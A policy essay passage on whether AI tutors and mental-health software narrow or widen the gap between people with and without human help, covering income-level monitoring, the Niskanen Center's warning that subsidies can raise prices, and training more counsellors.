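The main reply to the worry about a two-tier system is that many people get no human help now. Intensive tutoring often costs several thousand dollars a year, which few families can afford, so for most children the realistic alternative to an AI tutor is no tutor. Software could also help most where professionals are scarce, as in Sierra Leone, though the lessons there still needed a teacher.

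But software may not narrow the gap between people who have human help and people who don't, because both can use it. Some people who see a therapist also use generative AI for their mental health. If AI works best alongside human help, as it seems to in schools, those who already have a therapist or an attentive teacher may benefit most.

Software can help people who now get nothing and still lead to a two-tier service. A clinic with a waiting list could offer software to those waiting and keep its counsellors for everyone else. Later, under pressure to save money, it could decide that software is good enough for all its patients. To see whether software was adding to human help or replacing it, a government could record how many people at each income level see a human, use only software or get no help. If fewer poor people went without help and as many as before saw a human, software would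 be reaching people who used to get nothing. If fewer poor people saw a human while as many richer people did as before, the service would be becoming two-tier.

A government could try to prevent this by subsidising human services for poorer people, but *Cost Disease Socialism* (2021), from the American think tank the Niskanen Center, warns that such subsidies can raise prices instead of increasing supply. Suppose a town's counsellors are fully booked at £60 a session and the government gives every client £30 towards the fee. If nobody else can enter the profession, the fee could rise to £90. Clients would still pay £60, and the subsidy would go to the counsellors. The Niskanen Center blames rising costs overwhelmingly on regulation. Helland and Tabarrok tested the effect of regulation and found little support for that claim, but the warning about subsidies applies wherever licensing or slow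 training limits the number of staff.

Paying to train more counsellors would avoid this problem, though it would take longer to help anyone. In the meantime, a public clinic could reserve the counsellors it has for people with severe problems and for those who have tried the software without getting better, whatever their income.
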